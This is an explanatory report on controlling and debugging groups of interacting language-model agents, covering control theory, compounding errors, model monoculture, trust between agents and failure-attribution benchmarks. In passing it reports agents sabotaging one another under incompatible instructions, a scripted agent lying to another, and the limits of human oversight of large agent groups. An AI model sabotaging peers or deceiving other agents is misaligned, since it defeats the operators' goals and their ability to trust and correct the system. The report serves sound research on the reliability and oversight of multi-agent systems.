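# Controlling and debugging systems of many interacting language-model agents

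## What these systems are, and what it means to control or debug one

A multi-agent system is a set of two or more AI agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment, such as a folder of files or a website. The agents in this report run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and researchers now run them in groups of two to many thousands. Operators often cannot predict what a group will do, reproduce its results, or trace a bad result to one cause. They also disagree about how to fix these problems, partly because they use the word "control" for different abilities.

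### What an agent is

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called scaffolding, runs it in a loop with tools, memory and instructions, so that it can act over many steps. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) exclude fixed pipelines from the definition. They call a system a workflow if a programmer set the order of the steps in advance, even if a language model performs every step.

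The AI Village, a public experiment that the research initiative AI Digest started in April 2025, shows the loop clearly. Each agent has its own internet-connected computer, and the agents talk in a group chat. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes one turn. A server sends the model a prompt containing basic facts about its situation, the agent's own memory file and the latest events. The model replies with one action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the chat. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the next prompt. Every 40 actions, the agent writes a note of what to keep, and a fresh session starts from the updated file. Omissions from the file can change what an agent does later. Occasionally, an agent drops its Twitter account from its notes and never tweets again.

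A run is one execution of a system from start to end, and its trace is the record of the run's messages, tool calls and results. The Village doesn't quite fit the definition of a run because it continues from week to week, but each goal that the staff set can count as one.

### How agents are joined

In the most orderly arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial example, Claude's Research feature, in which one agent plans how to research a user's question and creates subagents that look for information in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* adds that a separate subagent handles the citations. The orchestrator uses a subagent much like any other tool, sending it a prompt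 and getting back a result. Reid and colleagues note that the subagents generally do not see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, they all work on the wrong thing.

Agents can also work as peers. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler. The agents had no orchestrator and did not chat. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the later one choose again. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in fees, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. In other peer groups, the agents communicate with one another. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects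 to search for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on each submission. The agents in the Village are also peers. It began with four agents running two hours a day, and by the summer of 2026 it had 27 running eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich (2026) in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

All of these are small beside the run that settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow, starting from smooth motion, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company split its agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups received the versions of the problem that call for a proof that the flow stays smooth, and others received the versions that call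 for a disproof. The group that found a disproof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and did so about 88 hours after the first agents started. During the run, staff pulled agents off other problems, swapped in a newer version of the model, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and feed them to the others. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

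Open populations have no common task. On Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that appeared in January 2026, AI agents with many different owners post, comment and vote. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The agents run on various models, and standing instructions give each its own "personality" and interests (*Attraction, Not Adaptation*, 2026). Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, found that some humans seemed to be posing as agents.

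Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, think that teams and societies of agents should be studied separately. They count a planner, a programmer and a reviewer building one piece of software as a team, not a society, because the three share a single goal even though their jobs differ. A society, in their view, needs members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and enough size and sustained contact to produce patterns that the members alone do not explain. They argue that nobody has yet built a system that meets this standard.

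For control, who owns the agents probably matters more than how many there are. Reid and colleagues separate governed systems, in which one organisation configures every agent, from open ones, in which no single organisation does. OpenAI could give 10,000 agents of its own a new prompt or model. The operator of an open site can change the site and ban accounts but cannot rewrite other people's agents.

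### Controllability and observability

Engineers have had precise terms for this since the middle of the twentieth century. Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, describes a system with two equations:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

The state x is everything about the system at step t that bears on its future. The input u is what the operator can choose, w stands for chance, and the output y is what the operator can see. In the simpler case without chance, the system is controllable if, for any two states, some finite series of inputs takes it from the first to the second. In the same case, it is observable if a finite record of inputs and outputs is enough to work out its starting state.

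Simple linear systems have an exact test for controllability. Suppose the state is a list of n numbers that changes according to xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, where uₜ is the input and A and B are fixed matrices. The columns of B give the directions in which an input can move the state immediately, the columns of AB give the directions of that input's effect one step later, and so on. The system is controllable exactly when the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B together span all n dimensions. An engineer can calculate this from A and B before running the system.

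Nobody has such matrices for a group of language-model agents. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats a single model as a dynamical system and analyses its controllability, observability and stability. A group has a far larger state, which includes every agent's current context, every memory file and every shared document. Each model also picks its words partly at random. Controllability for agents is therefore a matter of degree. It describes how close the available inputs can bring the system to a chosen outcome, and with what probability.

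An input can exist and still have little effect on the outcome. In another trial in *Patterns and problems*, Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Some groups were free to form teams as they liked, some had set roles, and some had one agent as chief executive whose orders the rest were to follow. The games were bad in all three cases, which the researchers attributed to the models' poor taste in games. That seems a fair reading, and it suggests a limit on controllability unrelated to coordination, since no way of organising a group will reach an outcome that its members cannot produce.

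Observability also varies widely. Researchers who study Moltbook from outside generally do not know which model, prompt, memory or tools lie behind an account, as *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) acknowledges. They can still sometimes infer hidden facts. Li (2026) investigated whether humans were behind the posts in which Moltbook agents founded religions and declared hostility to humanity. Many of the agents ran on software that activates them at regular intervals, and a human prompt disrupts that pattern, so Li measured how irregular the gaps between an account's posts were (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Together with evidence from content, ownership and network ties, this measure indicated that humans had driven most of the viral episodes.

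Inside a company, the problem is more often volume. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages. Reading one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take a person about ten months. Even in the Village, where the transcripts are public and there are few agents, Binksmith concedes that the staff miss a great deal of what happens.

### Debuggability, and a small example

Debuggability is how well people can reproduce, locate, explain and repair a failure. They may be able to do some of these but not others.

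Suppose three agents produce a report on a city's buses. A researcher agent reads web pages and writes notes, a writer agent turns the notes into a draft, and a checker agent compares the draft with the notes and approves it or sends it back. The finished report gives the fall in passengers as 31 percent, but the city's web page gives it as 13 percent.

The operator wants a report in which every figure matches its source. If the operator can change only the wording of the checker's instructions, they have little chance of getting one, because the checker sees only the notes, which already contain the 31. Letting the checker open the city's page makes such a report achievable but doesn't guarantee it, since the checker may still miss the mismatch.

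Now suppose that the trace holds the agents' messages and notes but no copy of the page, and that the city may have corrected a typing error on the page since the researcher agent read it. From the trace, we can't tell whether the agent misread a correct figure or accurately copied a wrong one. This is a failure of observability, and a saved copy of the page would have prevented it.

Suppose the copy exists and shows 13. To reproduce the failure, the operator runs the system 20 more times on the saved page, and the wrong figure appears in 6 of the runs. To locate it, the operator looks for the earliest wrong entry and finds it in the researcher's notes, though one might equally blame the checker, whose job was to catch mistakes. The explanation is that the scaffolding runs a table's columns together when it converts the page to text. The operator tests this by retyping the table as sentences,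 and the error disappears, so the repair is to use a better converter.

An operator can check whether a repair has worked by running the system again several times. If the error rate were still 30 percent, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row would be 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand, so 20 clean runs are good evidence that the repair worked. Rarer faults require many more runs. An error that occurs in 5 percent of runs would leave 20 runs clean 36 percent of the time even without a repair, and the operator would need 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. Running that many tests is cheap with three agents, but nobody will do it when each run costs several million dollars.

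Carlini's compiler shows how well debugging can go when the fault is in an ordinary program. When the 16 agents writing it reached the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had an established compiler, GCC, build a random majority of the kernel's files and left only the rest to the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside those remaining files. If it broke, the agents could narrow the search by building more of them with GCC. Some faults needed a further technique because they appeared only when two particular files were combined. These methods rely on a compiler treating the same file the same way each time. The agents that wrote the compiler are not consistent in this way, and a fault in how they work together would be much harder to isolate.

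### Predicting, steering and explaining

People who talk of "understanding" or "controlling" a group of agents may mean that they can predict what it will do, steer it, or explain afterwards what it did. Having only some of these abilities is more common than one might expect.

De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts on Moltbook draw most of the response, and that attention there follows regular statistical patterns, many of them familiar from human forums. An observer could use these patterns to forecast how attention will be distributed overall next month, but not to work out how to change it. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, steered their agents heavily but could not have predicted the result, so they had some groups look for a proof and others for a disproof. Li explained the viral posts after they had spread, but the explanation did not enable anyone to prevent the next one.

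A good forecast of what a group of agents will do is therefore weak evidence that anyone can steer the group, and a convincing post-mortem is weak evidence that anyone can forecast or steer it. Proposals for controlling these groups rely on forecasting, steering and explaining to different degrees. Some engineers would treat a group like other software, and find and fix its faults one by one. Advocates of probabilistic steering would choose interventions by how they change the frequency of each outcome, without trying to determine what happens in any single run. A person or an extra agent could supervise a run and step in when the work goes wrong. Designers could change the rules and setting the agents work under, rather than the agents themselves. Model developers could train better agents, in the hope that safe agents will make a safe group. For many tasks, it may be best to use fewer agents,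 or just one.

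## Why groups of agents are hard to predict and to align

The same difficulties affect all of these proposals. Some, such as the number of ways members can affect one another, are familiar from computer networks and committees. Others arise because the agents are often copies of one model.

### Interactions multiply

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160. The larger group has eight times as many agents but about 70 times as many pairs in which one agent could mislead, delay or overwrite the other. Few groups have every agent talking to every other. If 79 subagents talk only to their orchestrator, there are 79 links. But agents that share a folder or a website can affect one another without exchanging messages, so a diagram of who talks to whom will usually understate how many pairs can interact.

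*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared how many turns of reasoning single agents and groups took with the same computing budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average. Groups took 44.3 when an orchestrator directed the other agents and those agents also talked among themselves. Across all the designs tested, n agents took roughly 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 turns, so turns grew faster than the number of agents. The groups had at most four agents, so the formula may not hold for much larger ones. The number of turns also depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. Three agents averaged 11.4 turns when they worked separately and 26.1 when they talked as peers. Because the budget was fixed, turns used for coordination left less computing for the task.

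In a trial with larger groups, Anthropic had 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game and measured what proportion of their proposed code changes they merged into the shared program. The proportion fell as the groups grew, steeply for two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, groups running on these models opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively and closed few of them. Many proposals conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only groups running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their changes.

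### Errors compound

Suppose a task passes through 50 handoffs, each goes right 99 percent of the time, and one bad handoff spoils the result. If the handoffs are independent, all 50 go right in about 61 percent of runs (0.99⁵⁰).

Independence means that the success or failure of one handoff doesn't change the chances of the others. Without that assumption, the share of runs that succeed could be anywhere from 50 percent, if no two failures ever occur in the same run, to 99 percent, if they always occur together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, note that such limits are often too wide to be useful. For four agents that are each right 75 percent of the time, the lower limit on the chance that all four are right is zero.

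Errors in a real chain of agents are not independent. According to *Maat* (2026), later agents tend to treat what they receive as settled and build on it, so a discount invented by one agent can lead another to write a wrong invoice. A single agent that takes 50 steps also has to get them all right, and its later steps may be worse because its context has filled up. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) compare this loss with the information lost at each handoff. They measured both on a bookkeeping task and predicted that splitting the work among fresh agents would start to do better than using a single agent at about 10 steps. Splitting did do better at every length they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), but they didn't test tasks short enough to find where the advantage begins.

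A checker that catches and repairs nine in ten bad handoffs cuts the failure rate per handoff from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and 95 percent of runs succeed. This assumes that the checker is as good at spotting this maker's errors as it is at spotting others. Anchan and Sen multiply the checker's catch rate by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the degree to which its failures depend on the maker's. If ρ is one half, the checker effectively catches 45 percent of errors, and only 76 percent of runs succeed. They assume this discount and have not tested it, but something like it seems likely whenever a model checks the work of a copy of itself.

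Voting can achieve even more. For Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs that takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They gave each move to a fresh agent and kept collecting answers until one led every rival by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

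1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 0.99 and a lead of two votes, this is 99.99 percent. That would raise the success rate of the 50 handoffs from 61 to 99.5 percent. Their system completed more than a million moves without an error. The puzzle suits the method unusually well because every move has one right answer and an agent needs very little information to find it.

Voting does not correct an error that all the voters receive. In the bus report example, ten checkers reading the researcher's notes would all approve the 31 percent figure. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, add that the step that combines the votes can also fail, and that adding voters cannot bring the system's failure rate below that step's. They had three models read web pages about chemicals and vote on which hazard warnings applied. On pages with several warnings, the best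 model made no mistakes in 70 runs, the worst failed in 30 of 70, and the vote failed once. Voting would have helped an operator who did not know which model was best, but an operator who did know would have done at least as well using that model alone.

It is less clear how much all this matters in ordinary work. Kim and colleagues estimated that groups amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent when their agents worked separately and nobody checked the work, and 4.4 times when there was a central checker. But after the researchers controlled for other differences, such as how efficiently a group used its turns, error amplification no longer predicted how well the group did.

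### Agents change a shared environment at the same time

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure in which neither agent made a mistake. The agents were working on a live cluster, a set of machines that runs many services. An update had installed a bad version of the software on three services, and agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to make a test copy of one service, and the copy would receive some real traffic at the next release.

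A listed the services before the copy existed. B looked up the version its service was running and made the copy from that version, which was still the bad one. A then repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad version and was ready to receive traffic. This would not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started, because B would have copied the good version or A would have found the copy and repaired it too.

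The two agents came into conflict because each relied on information that had gone out of date. What an agent reads stays unchanged in its context, so it won't learn of a later change unless it looks again or someone tells it. Operators often tell agents to keep to separate files, but that wouldn't have prevented this conflict, since the two agents never changed the same thing. In ten tasks with conflicts of this sort, uncoordinated agents succeeded in 13 percent of trials.

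No one can test every order of events. Ten agents that each act once can do so in 3,628,800 different orders, and small differences in response time can change the order from one run to the next. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that agents planning together may settle on a different strategy depending on which of them proposes first.

Such conflicts are common among commercial coding agents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could create subagents (*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*). They found 804 instances of faulty coordination, a third of which involved shared files and environments. In one run, two subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, and one of them unknowingly continued with the other's test files. Some conflicts did little harm. In another run, a subagent replaced a program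 that the main agent had already written and compiled, but the main agent noticed, resolved the conflict and passed the official test.

### Copies of one model act alike

Agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to make the same choices, even when they have a huge number of options. In an early version of its game-building trial, Anthropic started 30 agents at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. According to *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models' choices are much more alike than people's when there is no reward for matching.

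A shared strategy can do more harm than a shared branch name, because it can bring a system to a halt. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. Frequent requests are sensible when an agent has the queue to itself, so testing one agent alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

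Similarity also undermines the idea that there is safety in numbers. If the errors of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgment is worth about as much as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. However large N becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation was 0.70, which made the ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies did not make the market more accurate. Mixing in a second model raised the figure to about 2.3. The researchers traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. The model is small and old by current standards,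 and the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the correlation.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a strong dependence between agents' failures in a different setting, with 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90 percent of the time. Some tasks may be hard for any model, but the dependence weakened when the researchers replaced one copy with a different model. Using a replacement from another company did not weaken it further. An operator who buys from two vendors to get independent judgments may therefore get less independence than they expect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

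Better models may make this worse. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market situations. They removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left across pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models agreed more in this remaining behaviour, whether or not the same company had made both. The evidence is only suggestive, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

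They also simulated a market, where adding AI traders brought the price closer to the true value when the available information was sound. When every trader saw the same false commentary claiming that the asset was overvalued by 25 to 30 percent, adding AI traders moved the price further from the true value. With only AI traders, the average pricing error in that case rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

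Similarity makes a group of agents easier to predict in one respect, since a few copies are a fair guide to what the rest will do in the same situation. But similar agents also tend to make the same mistakes, so their mistakes don't cancel out. Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ more than those in its trials, because they will have different histories and often different models.

### Agents misjudge whom to trust

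Agents in a group have to rely on one another's reports, and some reports will be false. Anthropic tested whether models notice when another agent is lying. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, relying only on reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could detect the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

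Anthropic's researchers also ran a test that psychologists call a hidden profile, in which agents do badly if they trust each other too little. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, taken together, favoured the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

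*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses an evacuation task to show how a group can go wrong. Four agents must choose between West City, across a bridge; East Town, through a tunnel; and North Hill. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the other two places are well prepared. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has stopped the truck. None of these facts seems decisive alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill.

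Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. The agents could use a private fact once someone had stated it, but they failed to volunteer their own or ask what the others knew. Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of experiments in which people spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on those only one of them knew. On the three tasks that Li, Naito and Shirado gave to both people and agents, human groups were right 38.5 percent of the time after discussion and groups of GPT-4.1 agents 23.3 percent.

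It's unclear how much of this problem better models will solve. Li, Naito and Shirado found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of that model would do. Anthropic reports that performance rises with capability, but in its results one model did well and several did badly, which is weak evidence of a trend.

An operator also cannot fix both failures by telling agents to be more or less sceptical. The lying scout is a lone source that contradicts the others, but the agent with the decisive fact is often one too. Discounting lone dissenters will protect agents from the liar but make them ignore the colleague who is right, and taking every dissenter seriously will make them believe the liar. Agents need to judge each source separately, by its past record and by what it stands to gain.

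In one test in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models that received a history of four peers' answers picked out the most reliable peer more than 90 percent of the time. Agents interacting for the first time have no such history. Anthropic's researchers concluded that their models have the abstract knowledge that agreement is not proof, but seldom apply it unless prompted.

### Why this makes alignment hard

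Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. With a single agent, those people at least know where to look for its goal, because there is one model, one set of instructions and one context. A group's goal is spread across the orchestrator's prompt, the instructions for each role, memory files and the messages agents use to pass the task on, and parts of it can be lost between them. In one of the coding runs that Li and colleagues annotated, the main agent had to rebuild a software package and split the work among five subagents, but assigned the core module to none of them. The package passed none of its tests, and it would still have failed if the subagents had been more obedient.

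Agents working on the same files can also disagree about what the user wants, or one may be following a plan that another has dropped. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that current systems synchronise the agents' work but not their assumptions. Version-control software detects conflicting edits but cannot detect conflicting assumptions.

Testing agents one at a time will miss much of a group's behavior. Hu and colleagues warn that agents that individually score well on avoiding bias can still reinforce one another's biases in conversation. Anthropic's researchers conclude that making individual agents intelligent or aligned does not guarantee that they will coordinate. In another of their trials, agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another.

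It is hard for a person to inspect a large group of agents and correct whatever has drifted, because the group produces more than anyone can read and its state changes during the inspection. The agents have much the same problem. Kim and colleagues describe how agents have to compress what they know into messages, and how their pictures of the world gradually diverge. A summary written for a human supervisor is also a compressed message. To make it short enough to read, an agent has to decide what to leave out, and it may well leave out something the supervisor needs to know.

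## The case for finding and fixing faults one by one

Many engineers accept that groups of agents are hard to predict but still see them as software with bugs. On this view, most failures come from bad specifications, bad handoffs and missing checks. Programmers have spent decades repairing such faults in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines.

Many of the faults in these groups have known remedies. Agents that flood a queue with 30 requests per second repeat a mistake that network engineers dealt with long ago by making each program wait longer after every refusal. The two agents that left a faulty version of the software on a live cluster had both relied on outdated information, and many databases guard against this by cancelling a job if anything it read has since changed. If an orchestrator fails to assign the core module of a package, a short program could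 catch the omission by comparing the lists of modules and assignments.

Some failures are as mundane as a formatting error. *MASLab* (2025) examines poor results from AgentVerse, a system that recruits a team of agents for each task. The underlying model, the small Qwen-2.5-14B, had to list the team in a fixed format, and when it got the format wrong, the system gave no answer. Format errors made up 53 percent of the failures on a set of exam questions and 57 percent on a set of mathematics problems. This was an outlier with an old model, but anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the agents reasoned badly together.

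The usual way of fixing a bug requires an engineer to reproduce it, but a group of agents rarely behaves the same way twice.

### Why a rerun differs

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The program running the model turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws a token at random. If only two tokens are in contention, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the first is drawn 52 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73 percent of the time at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100 percent.

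Reruns often differ even at a temperature of zero, because the model's scores for each token can change slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A model's scores come from billions of such additions, and a server processes requests from many customers in batches. The size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the same prompt may get slightly different scores when the server is busy. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can swap their ranking, and the text then continues from a different word.

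A group of agents adds variation of its own. A message may reach an agent before it acts in one run and after it acts in the next. Websites change, search engines reorder their results, and vendors update models without renaming them. These differences accumulate, so if a run makes 100 model calls and each has a 1 percent chance of departing from the original in a way that matters, only about 37 percent of reruns will follow the original path to the end.

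Engineers can remove much of this variation. Whoever runs the model can fix the random draws with a seed, a number that determines them all, and can make the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Fixed-order arithmetic is slower, and customers who rent a model over the internet usually cannot demand it. They can instead record every model reply and tool result in the order they arrived, and play the recording back. This reproduces the failed run exactly, even if a web page has changed since. But the recording holds only the replies to messages that the agents sent. Once an engineer edits one of those messages, the agents that read it need new replies, which can again vary randomly.

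To test how a run would have gone if something had been different, the engineer needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agents' state partway through the run, from which it can continue. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AGDebugger that saves a checkpoint before each message. An agent that only executes code has almost nothing to save. For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger saves the page's address and how far down the agent had scrolled, but not the state of the page's scripts or the website's servers. The researchers accepted an approximate restoration because an agent looks at its situation again before it continues. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot undo an email that an agent has already sent.

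### Tracing a failed run

In one of the failed runs that Epperson and colleagues used, the task was to find out how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 regular season had that season. The question came from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. The team was Microsoft's Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a programmer and an agent that executes code. The correct answer is 519, but the team gave a wrong answer after 71 messages.

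An engineer would start with the trace. In ordinary distributed software, a tracing tool gives each operation an identifier and records the operation that caused it, its start and end times, and its inputs and outputs. The engineer can use these records to rebuild the run as a tree. For the baseball run, one branch would lead from the orchestrator's instruction to the web surfer's model call, then to the click, then to the page that came back.

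Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had built multi-agent systems. The developers wrote every message to one long text file and read it afterwards. To test a change, they had to restart the whole run and wait for it to reach the point where the error had occurred, and sometimes the error didn't recur.

The researchers then asked six people to find the errors in the baseball run and one other run. In the baseball run, the web surfer had reached the right page but misread the table of statistics. The orchestrator's instructions were too vague and never mentioned sorting the table by walks. The agents also kept falling back on a famous player from the 1977 team. Five of the six people preferred AGDebugger to a version without resets, but they described the errors equally well with either version.

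### Naming the kind of fault

An engineer with hundreds of failures needs to know which kinds are common. The best-known list is MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It is based on six expert annotators' study of runs of seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and it was repeatedly tested to see whether the annotators applied it in the same way. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The first group, specification issues, includes disobeying the task's requirements and repeating steps. The second, misalignment between agents, includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring what another agent said. The third covers failures to verify the result.

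The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the rate at which the raters agree and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would make them agree half the time, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agree on 94 percent of cases. That is high, but the annotators had helped to refine the definitions, and newcomers would probably agree less.

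The baseball run arguably fits all three groups, since the orchestrator gave a vague instruction, the web surfer didn't ask what it meant, and no agent caught the wrong answer. A taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because real failures can have several interacting causes.

MAST also fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST's runs came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context and answers to a different person, some of MAST's failures cannot happen, such as the loss of a shared conversation history. Other failures occur that MAST does not include, such as one the paper calls "undiscovered capability". The engineers' view may therefore suit a company's own agents better than an open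 site such as Moltbook.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A taxonomy helps an engineer decide where to focus in general. To repair a particular run, the engineer needs failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures for this task. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for particular questions, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

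The benchmark defines an agent's mistake at a given step as a "decisive error" if correcting that action would have made the failed run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the benchmark counts the earliest as the cause. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, try to match the labels. It named the agent most accurately when given the whole log at once, and was correct 53.5 percent of the time. It named the step most accurately when shown the log one step at a time, but was correct only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing.

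Scores have since risen a good deal. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also used GPT-4o but gave it a procedure called EMFA. EMFA finds the step where the failure became visible and works out which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It then follows the error forwards, marking where it entered, where it spread and where an agent corrected it. It also searches separately for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four suspects. For each, the model judges whether a small correction would have saved the run. Without the search for loops, accuracy by step on the algorithm-generated teams fell from 50 to 33 percent.

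Newer models do about as well without any procedure, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the percentage of failures in which each method identified the right agent or step. The 2025 row shows the best score in each column when the model did not have the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Generated teams, agent | Generated teams, step | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step |
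|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (Zhang and colleagues) | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.1 | 16.6 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o with EMFA, 2026 (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The best scores by step in the tests by Zheng and colleagues were slightly higher: 52.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra on the generated teams and 39.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on Magentic-One. These small differences mean little. All the Magentic-One percentages are multiples of 1/28, so the test probably had only 28 runs, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by one run. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6 percent by agent and 63.9 percent by step for a model trained specially for attribution, but it used a different set of failures, which may be easier.

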